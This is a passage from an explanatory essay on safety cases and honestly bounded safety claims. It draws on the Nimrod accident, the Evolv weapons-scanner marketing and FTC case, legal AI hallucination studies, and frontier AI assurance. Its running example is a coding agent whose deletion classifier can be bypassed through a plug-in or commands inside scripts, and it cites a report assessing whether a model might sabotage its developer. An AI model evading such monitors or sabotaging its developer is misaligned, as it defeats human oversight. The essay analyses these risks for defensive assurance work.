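| Every command passes through the classifier | Rebutting: a maintenance plug-in sends commands straight to the server | True, so the claim must exclude the plug-in |
| The classifier flagged all 300 planted commands | Undermining: the developers had used 60 of them to tune the classifier | True, so 240 valid cases remain |
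| A classifier that flags the planted commands will flag those in use | Undercutting: the agent often puts commands inside scripts, and the test had no scripts | True, and in a new test the classifier flags 40 of 50 such scripts |
| A flagged command cannot run | Rebutting: the agent could reword the command and try again | False, because a flag ends the session |

The company can no longer use the word "prevents" in its top claim. The classifier missed none of the 240 direct commands, which puts the 95% upper bound on that miss rate at about 1.2%. For scripts, the measured miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. The top claim becomes something like: "This version of the classifier flags at least 98.7% of direct commands that would delete production data, and roughly 80% of scripts that would do so. It does not inspect commands from the maintenance plug-in."

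It may be better to change the system than to reword the claim. Once the company knows about the plug-in and the scripts, it could remove the plug-in and take away the agent's permission to delete production data. Hawkins wants safety cases to drive design in this way, and his method has engineers look for challenges after adding each layer of the argument, before they build on it. If a company looks for defeaters only after launch, rewording the claim may be the only change it can still make.

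### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, entered a bay in the lower fuselage, and ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. The Military Aviation Authority describes it as "at least as likely as not" that no technical failure caused the fire, which would mean that each piece of equipment involved was working as its designers intended.

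The danger came from three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, and preparing the Nimrod's was the best opportunity to find the flaw. According to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

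BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The resulting document contained false statements about the very bay where the fire broke out. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them:

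- The document credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither.
- It described the hot-air duct as in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout flights.
- It relied on insulation around the ducts, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. Couplings had leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

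Maintainers or aircrew could have corrected these errors, but nobody at the Nimrods' home base, RAF Kinloss, had taken part in the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people there even knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a way to document what they already knew. The clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it came from before mid-air refuelling became permanent, about halfway through the aircraft's service, and before the fleet began flying more intensively in the late 1990s.

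BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73 in the log, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task. The review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

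So few operators had heard of the safety case that it can hardly have changed how they flew or maintained the aircraft, but it misled the people who had to approve it. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the false claim of fire protection could also have discouraged anyone from thinking further about the hazard.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but bringing them in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. Each aircraft type would have one concise document, backed by a single risk register and maintained throughout its life. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. In a later speech to the oil and gas industry, published as the Judiciary's *Piper 25*, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, and the regulator's manual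 still calls them safety cases.

### Confirmation bias and faulty reasoning

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is the problem. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", because some supporting evidence always exists. People who set out to prove that a system is safe will notice that evidence and interpret ambiguous findings as support for their case. She concludes that regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety.

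The persuasiveness of a safety case matters less than how hard it would have been to make the same case for an unsafe system. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a system is safe, and engineers can produce a persuasive case for 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. Seeing such a case should raise the reader's confidence only to 90.5%. Approval from reviewers who would pass 90% of safe systems but only 30% of unsafe ones would, by itself, justify raising it from 90% to 96%.

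The Nimrod review blamed the way people had prepared and checked the aircraft's safety case, along with the original design and years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. Leveson overstates her point when she writes that it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. But the accident does support her wider view that a system can be dangerous even when every component works. Her alternative method, STPA, starts from a model of how a system is controlled and looks for ways it could behave unsafely. She reports that an STPA analysis of a US missile defence system found so many possible routes to an accidental launch that testing and deployment stopped for six months. Although she is reporting on her own method, this is an example of a search for danger that changed a decision.

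Other engineers disagree about how far the bias can be avoided. According to the abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked sceptically in a 2014 thread on the System Safety Mailing List, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, why the representatives who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". His question is a fair challenge to anyone who blames safety cases in particular, although he offered no measurements.

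Arguments can also be faulty without bias. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) had two reviewers independently read three real safety cases and then agree on which of their objections were valid.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
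| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the case for flying aircraft closer together was evidence that did not bear on the claim. For example, the case included four premises to support the validity of the flight crews' training, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The case for managing the whole airspace was based on the safety of each region and did not cover what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft to another's. The researchers call this fallacious composition. The safety argument for the coding agent could contain a similar fallacy if the agent's classifier checks each command separately and two commands that are harmless on their own do damage together.

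The small overlap between the reviewers' findings suggests that they missed some fallacies. In the whole-airspace case, one reviewer found 10 and the other found 8, but they had only 4 in common, for a total of 14. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many of the animals caught on one day are caught again on another. The same method gives an estimate of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies here, so the reviewers would have missed 6. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all fallacies are equally easy to find. An argument that contains a fallacy can also have a true conclusion. Greenwell and colleagues examined the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, and two of the three cases were preliminary.

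They turned their findings and several philosophers' lists into a checklist of 33 fallacies. They left out deliberate deception and wishful thinking, which they thought unlikely to appear in safety arguments. The Nimrod review, published three years later, found a concealed list of open hazards and a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. A reader of the written argument might not have seen either problem, so reviewers need to check the aircraft as well as the argument's logic.

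### Arguing against the claim

Goodenough and colleagues address the problem of one-sided evidence with an approach they later called eliminative argumentation. In this approach, a successful test adds confidence only by removing a specific reason for doubt.

Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review had found no ambiguities, and the logs showed no user errors. The researchers listed six ways this evidence could mislead, such as the experts having reviewed an outdated design or the logs being inaccurate. They treated four as eliminated, which left the possibilities that the people in the trial were unusual and that the conditions in which they used the keypad were unusual. The researchers write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

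The score is not a 67% probability. One remaining doubt may matter more than all the eliminated ones, and an author could raise the score to 14|16 by adding ten trivial doubts and dismissing them all. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each defeater was included or dismissed, so that reviewers can check the reasons. Goodenough and colleagues attach little importance to the total and more to the list of remaining doubts. For the keypad, a buyer could see from that list that a trial with typical users is needed.

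At least one software company, BlackBerry QNX, has adopted the approach. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find problems. The idea is plausible, but the company is describing its own practice, and an engineer whose employer wants to ship the product may still choose doubts that are easy to remove.

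Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a different remedy. It keeps the positive argument for safety but requires a systematic search for defeaters and asks developers to state any remaining doubts. The standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning confidence that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the judgement. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explain how this works in their software. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, and every claim that depends on that part, up to the top claim, then counts as unsupported. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the developers must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept a small residual risk. If it refutes the doubt, they can keep the record for later reviewers.

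Software like this would have shown the Nimrod's top claim as unsupported while a doubt about hazard H73 remained unresolved, but only if someone had entered the doubt. The software treats each step of an argument as sound until someone challenges it, so an unexamined argument can look as complete as one that has passed a rigorous review. Readers therefore need to know who looked for defeaters and what they had to gain from finding any.

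### Evidence that assurance cases improve safety

Nobody has shown convincingly that assurance cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) judge the evidence poor, although all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method. The main effectiveness study they cite relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They consider reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

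A controlled comparison of safety cases with other methods would be difficult. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay two teams to develop the same system in different ways. Serious accidents are also rare, so even a good comparison might have to run for decades before it showed a difference. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so it is more useful to compare safety cases with whatever else the same money would buy, such as detailed technical standards. They think it very unlikely that a safety case has no effect, because it takes money from other safety work and may convince engineers that it is valuable even when it isn't.

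This lack of evidence neither refutes nor confirms Leveson's objection. The more modest case for writing an argument down is that reviewers can then check its assumptions, for example by going to see whether a bay has the fire protection the argument assumes.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case that concludes with a very low probability needs one more correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the accident and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The overall risk is

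P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the claimed risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Lowering the calculated risk further barely reduces the total risk. If engineers improved the design until the calculated risk was one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 10,000. Halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would nearly halve the total. A buyer who sees an extremely low figure should therefore ask how well the argument was reviewed before asking for an even lower figure.

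The chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is are both hard to estimate. The second is the risk someone would assign to the system without the argument, and it need not be high. If similar systems have an accident rate of one in 100,000, the total risk in the example is only about 1.1 in a million. A critic who chose pessimistic numbers without a source could make almost any system look dangerous. Earlier review findings can help estimate the chance of a flaw, and accident records for similar systems can help estimate the risk if there is one.

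This correction changes bounded claims much less. If the coding agent's stated miss rate on direct commands is 1.2%, but there is a 5% chance that the test was invalid and the true rate is 20%, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is less than double the stated figure, whereas the one-in-a-million claim was wrong by a factor of a hundred. The correction affects absolute claims most, because any chance of a flaw makes a stated risk of zero false.

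### What a proof guarantees

Some researchers hope to avoid these doubts by replacing test results with mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can then check the proof without trusting the system or its developers.

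A proof can cover every case in the model, including attacks that no tester thought of. For the coding agent, engineers might prove that no command can reach the production database except through the classifier, because the rules for routing commands are precise enough. Such a proof would be far stronger than a test of a few hundred commands. Proving that the classifier recognises every harmful command is much harder, because somebody must first define "harmful" mathematically for every command and every database.

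A proof guarantees a property of a model, under the model's assumptions. If the model omits the maintenance plug-in, the proof about routing can be flawless while commands from the plug-in delete the database. Similarly, a formal proof of the Nimrod's safety could have started from the false premise that the bay had a fire suppression system, and a computer check of the proof would have found no error. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) therefore treats proof as one step within an assurance case and asks the same questions of it as of other steps, namely whether the claims, evidence and inferences are valid.

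Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats involve human bodies, societies and physical environments, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a strong guarantee. Supporters can reply that a model can include its own uncertainty and that a guarantee can be probabilistic. This answers the objection that the approach requires perfect knowledge, but someone still has to show that the stated uncertainty is wide enough. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, a computer-checked proof nearly eliminates errors of deduction but does not reduce the chance that the model is wrong.

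A vendor can describe a proof accurately by naming the property proved and the assumptions it depends on. An operator who reads "We have proved that commands from the agent cannot bypass the classifier, provided that the plug-in is disabled" can check whether the plug-in is disabled. If the vendor instead calls the system "mathematically guaranteed safe," the claim has the authority of mathematics but omits that condition.

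### Safety cases and audits for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries out Assurance 2.0 on a case about misuse of a model for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", and the evidence for it is open to an objection, called a defeater. Developers using Assurance 2.0 can defeat the objection, mitigate the problem, or accept it as a residual risk. For the exercise, the paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it can detect them.

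The claim depends heavily on that assumption. If some attacks take longer than a day to detect, the claim as written is false, and a bounded version would give the share of attacks detected within a day. Doubt about whether monitoring can detect novel attacks at all would be far more serious, since nobody can test monitoring on attacks that haven't been invented. The paper also found that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong evidence must be, so developers choose their own.

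Developers' reports have moved away from absolute claims. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether one of its models might act against the company's interests in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic thus admits some risk, but gives no number for "very low" that later events could contradict. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. These disagreements are more informative than the approval because they show which steps of the argument an outsider found weak.

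Outside reviews vary in depth, and a reader told only that "an auditor approved it" cannot tell whether the auditor looked briefly at documents or spent months testing with full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the difference, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that could withstand attempts by the company to deceive its auditors. The levels describe how thorough the audit is, not how safe the system is, so a dangerous model could in principle receive a high one. Vendors would need to make that clear, or buyers may read a high level as a high degree of safety.

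Outside audits are about to become more common. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before they have those standards to audit against. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Whether the new auditors do better will depend on whether their contracts give them access to the evidence, time to read it, and the freedom to report which hazards remain open.

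## Wording the claim for the people who will rely on it

Few operators read an assurance case or an audit report. A guard at a school entrance or an engineer with a new coding agent instead sees a product page, a training slide or a line on a screen. Whoever writes that text decides which known limits to tell the people who have to work around them.

### The parts of a bounded claim

The reworded claim about the coding agent's classifier gave miss rates for two kinds of command and named a plug-in that the classifier does not cover. An engineer who read it would still not know how often the classifier interrupts harmless work, what happens after a miss, or which checks they still have to do themselves. A usable claim has seven parts. For the coding agent, they might read as follows, with invented details where the earlier example gave none.

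| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Commands that would delete production data |
| Operating conditions | This version of the classifier, for direct commands and scripts, with the maintenance plug-in switched off |
| Miss rate and its uncertainty | Direct commands: 0 of 240 (95% upper bound 1.2%). Scripts: 10 of 50 (20%, interval 10% to 34%) |
| False alarm rate | 3 of 1,000 harmless commands; each false alarm ends the session |
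| What happens on a miss | The command runs at once, with no warning. The latest backup may be 24 hours old |
| What the operator must still do | Read every script before it runs |
| Expiry | The next update to the classifier or the agent, or 12 months after the test |

False alarms can cause harm, as missed hazards can. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes a lawsuit against Omnilert, whose software scans camera footage for guns. Four Maryland teenagers allege that police handcuffed them at gunpoint in October 2025 over a bag of Doritos, even though the original alert had already been cancelled. Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop using a system. A Pennsylvania high school switched off another company's detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

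Any task that a safety claim leaves to the operator must be one a person can do. An engineer whose agent writes 300 scripts a day cannot read them all, and a claim that requires it mainly determines who will be blamed. In that case, the company should restrict the agent or openly accept the risk.

The claim should lapse at its expiry date or at the next software update, whichever comes first.

### What Evolv promised

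Evolv Technologies sells a walk-through scanner, Evolv Express, as a replacement for metal detectors. Its software compares what people carry with stored "signatures" of weapons, so it can ignore keys and computers. In 2021 the chief executive, Peter George, said the signatures covered "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives" (quoted in BBC News, *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*). On its website, the company promised "Weapons-Free Zones". In its annual report for 2021, Evolv told investors that its products had "proven threat detection performance with low nuisance alarm rate".

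The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, had tested the scanner that year. Its public report gave Express 2.84 out of 3, which Evolv explained was a composite of 41 "functional areas". The security research firm IPVM obtained the unpublished version, which gave knife detection 1.3 out of 3. IPVM also found that the 41 areas included whether staff received an email after a detection and whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. If all areas were weighted equally, a zero for knives would have lowered the average only to about 2.81, so a school could learn almost nothing about knife detection from the composite score.

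In the unpublished report, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, which matches 10 misses and gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 63%. IPVM reports a detection rate of 53%, or 47% missed, so the two figures may come from averaging the knives differently. In both accounts, the scanner never detected some types of knife. The average therefore depends heavily on which knives the testers brought, and a student carrying one of the undetectable types would get through every time.

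Express detected guns much more reliably. It caught many types every time, but only 92% of micro-compact pistols. WCNC Charlotte reported that the scanner missed one kind of gun on two walkthroughs. If these are the same result, the testers made about 24 attempts with that pistol, and the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 27%.

The testers recommended "full transparency to potential customers". Drafts that IPVM obtained show that an Evolv vice-president changed a warning that large harmless items "will produce false alerts" to "may produce". The published report used the softer wording. NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback and edited nothing directly. It added that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as a validation.

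### The knife in Utica

In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools as part of a $3.7 million system. On 31 October a student brought a knife into Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. The knife was seven inches long according to US regulators and more than nine according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. After an investigation, the superintendent, Brian Nolan, said the system "was not designed to detect knives". Evolv's press releases had listed knives among the weapons the system could detect.

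School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, which Gizmodo reports was double the earlier rate. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but could not afford to replace those at its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, each because someone had reported it.

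Evolv also changed the wording on its website. "Weapons-Free Zones" became "Safe Zones" and then "Safer Zones", and Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, noticed that "10X faster than metal detectors" had become "up to 10X faster". Each edit made the claim harder to disprove, since even a scanner that caught one knife in a hundred would make a school safer, but none of them gave schools an estimate of how many knives the scanners would miss.

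### The FTC's complaint and order

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, beat metal detectors on speed and accuracy, and cut labour costs by 70%. All five commissioners voted to file the complaint together with a settlement.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarised the allegation that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that settings which caught more weapons raised the false alarm rate to as much as 50%. A vendor can truthfully report good detection at one setting and few false alarms at another, but a school can use only one setting at a time. A bounded claim must therefore give the detection and false alarm rates for the same setting.

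Ferguson also described a second count, about the NCS4 report. The FTC alleged that Evolv called the test "fully independent" even though the company had helped design it, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

A court entered the settlement on 5 December 2024. Its terms, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allow Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv can therefore publish any miss rate it can support, although the digital rights group EFF described the terms as a ban on making such claims at all and asked what the company had left to sell. The order also covers claims that a product's name implies, an issue that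 also arose in California's ruling on Tesla's marketing.

The order also gave some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 the right to cancel, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners. Ferguson supported the whole order but thought the cancellation right was at the "very edge" of the agency's authority. Holyoak, another commissioner, dissented from that part because she thought it rewrote existing contracts.

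The order prescribed the exact wording of the notice to these schools. The notice states that the FTC considered some marketing claims misleading, but it doesn't give a miss rate or a false alarm rate, or mention knives. A principal could learn from it that the old claim was unreliable, but not what claim should replace it.

Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the order, but said publicly that it disagreed with them. Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* quotes its interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, as saying that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". He also told BBC News that the inquiry was about "past marketing language" (*US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*). He was right that the case was about advertising. A product can be useful and still fall short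 of its advertisements, so the FTC did not need to prove that Express was worthless. But the agency did allege specific failures to detect weapons, and the fact that it didn't challenge the product's basic effectiveness is not evidence of how well the product works.

### What the subway trial left unmeasured

New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. The police published the results only after repeated requests from the news outlet City & State (2024). The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

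People have drawn two very different false alarm figures from these counts. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives 4.29%, which is the 118 false alarms divided by all scans. Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, gives 90%, which is the same 118 divided by the 130 alarms. Only the first figure is close to the false alarm rate. A passenger may care more about that one, but an officer deciding how to approach someone after an alarm needs the second.

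Neither figure gives the miss rate, because nobody counted the weapons that got through. The same published results fit any of these possibilities:

| Knives found | Knives missed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 3 | 20% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 48 | 80% | 4.4% |

The absence of guns is just as ambiguous, since the scanners may have missed some or none may have passed through. The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure", which is fair for a search for guns that found none, but the counts are not evidence that the scanners are bad at detecting guns. The police could have measured that by sending officers through with concealed test weapons and counting the alarms. The police also did not say whether the 12 knives were illegal or tools that passengers may carry.

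Evolv's own totals also leave out missed guns. *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* advertises more than 500 firearms detected a day among more than 4 million people screened. That is about one detection per 8,000 people, and the figure would be the same whether 5 guns or 5,000 were missed each day.

### The claim the evidence allows

An honest claim for the version that NCS4 tested might read:

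> Evolv Express alerts staff to people who may be carrying metal weapons. In a 2021 test at a high sensitivity setting, it missed large knives in 10 of 24 walkthroughs (42%, 95% interval 22% to 63%), and it missed some types every time. It missed one type of small pistol in about 2 of 24 walkthroughs and detected many other types of gun every time. The test did not measure false alarms on laptops and other large items. One school had a false alarm rate of 50% after raising the sensitivity. When the scanner misses a weapon, staff get no alert and the person walks in with it. Staff must search after every alert and need another way to find knives. These figures do not apply after a change to the software or the sensitivity setting.

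For the guard at the door, one sentence matters most: "This scanner misses many knives, so no alert does not mean no knife."

The claim has weak points. The knife figures come from one small exercise, and NCS4 did not regard its reports as research. The false alarm rate comes from a different site, where the setting may also have been different. In *Stand By Me*, the privacy group S.T.O.P. and IPVM report that scanners at New York venues flagged one visitor in four, and up to 54% on rainy days, though none of those flagged had a weapon. Both organisations criticise Evolv, but the gap between their figure and the subway's 4.3% is a good reason for a school to measure its own rate.

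The public evidence doesn't support any miss rate for the current version. Evolv lists tests by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025 and by two other organisations in 2024, but the reports are available only to authorised bodies or under a confidentiality agreement. The company also notes that there is no universal standard for weapons detection. A school can ask for the reports and test the scanner with its own knives before relying on it.

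### Legal research tools

Software vendors made similar promises to lawyers. After several lawyers had filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, vendors began selling research tools that look up real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, and Casetext claimed that its assistant did not make up facts.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 legal questions to the leading tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. GPT-4, a general chatbot without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. With this sample size, the 95% confidence interval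 for the 17% rate is about 12% to 23%.

LexisNexis's claim could still be true despite this result if read literally, because a linked citation can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it follows. The company's claim covered only invented citations, while a lawyer cares about any wrong statement of law. Only the word "linked" signaled this difference, and a busy reader could easily miss it.

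Tools can also avoid errors by not answering. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but it gave full and accurate answers to only about a fifth of the questions, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. The rate of refused or incomplete answers therefore matters for much the same reason as a scanner's false alarm rate. Some questions also contained intentional false premises, so the error rates reflect a harder test than ordinary legal work.

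Those products have since changed, so the 2024 figures are out of date. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested three newer legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the result does not update the rates for their tools. In a trial with law students, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) found about as many hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, as in work done without AI. An absolute claim would be wrong for these tools too, but a modest comparison with unaided lawyers could be accurate and attractive.

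A vendor could write: "Every linked citation opens a real document. In our latest test, on [date], [X]% of answers misdescribed the law or the document. Read each case before you cite it." The first sentence makes an absolute claim, which software can check. The second needs the date of the test and the error rate it measured.

### What the rules require

Medical device makers already have to tell users about remaining risks. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through safer design, then through protective measures, and only then through safety information. They must then judge whether the overall residual risk is acceptable and, if it is, disclose the significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device. Disclosure comes after that judgement, so a manufacturer cannot make an unacceptable device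 acceptable by warning users about it.

The guidance accompanying the standard separates instructions for avoiding harm from descriptions of the remaining risk. "Search every flagged bag" is an instruction, and "misses about 42% of large knives" is a description. A guard who gets only the instruction has no reason to search bags the scanner did not flag.

The EU's AI Act sets comparable duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

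These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act would not settle either example here. Its list of high-risk uses does not name weapons scanners, and it covers legal research for courts but not for law firms. Article 13 does not specifically require a miss rate or a confidence interval, so a provider might report only overall accuracy, which can hide a high miss rate. The instructions also go to the organisation that deploys the system, so a guard or a nurse will see the limits only if an employer passes them on.

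### Objections to stating the limits

A stated miss rate might lead people to reject a tool that would help them. Suppose students bring ten large knives to a school in a year. A scanner with a 42% miss rate would let in about four, while an entrance without screening would let in all ten. A parent who hears only "misses 42% of knives" may conclude that the scanner is useless. Adding a comparison with whatever the school would otherwise use would correct that impression. The comparison may be unwelcome to Evolv, since IPVM argues that an ordinary metal detector would catch the small pistol practically every time.

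Buyers have not left Evolv in large numbers so far. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* found that schools kept their scanners, and the company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). This is weak evidence that vendors lose few sales by being honest about a product's limits, because many buyers may never have seen a miss rate and some, like Utica, could not afford to switch. We can also learn little from sales about how guards respond to a stated limit, which needs to be tested in experiments.

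A scanner can deter students who believe it works, whatever its miss rate, so a school might prefer that they never learn that rate. In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah school district called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and said fewer weapons had come onto campus since they arrived. But students can find out from experience that scanners miss weapons. Nolan recalled that the Utica students caught with knives said they had walked straight through the scanners.

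Evolv also argues that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a "blueprint". That is a good reason to withhold which knives get through, as BBC News also did, but not to claim that the scanner detects "all weapons". The company could publish an overall detection rate and give security staff the details in confidence, provided that those details reach the staff working at the door.

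Companies often respond to such criticism with a general disclaimer. Evolv's website now includes a footnote that no security solution "will stop all threats, all the time". In its annual report for 2025, Evolv warned investors about the consequences if its products "fail to detect threats". Both statements are true and would remain true if the miss rate rose from 1% to 50%. Because these warnings would apply to any scanner, they cannot help a guard decide whether to search a bag.

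Some absolute claims are justified. If a coding agent's account has no permission to delete production data, its maker can say that the agent cannot delete that data through that account, and an engineer can check the permissions. A proof can support an equally firm claim about a precisely defined property. Absolute statements about what a safeguard does not do are also often accurate and useful. For example, a school that had read "do not rely on this scanner to find knives" in March 2022 could have kept its metal detectors.

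## Introducing the system: what operators do with what they are told

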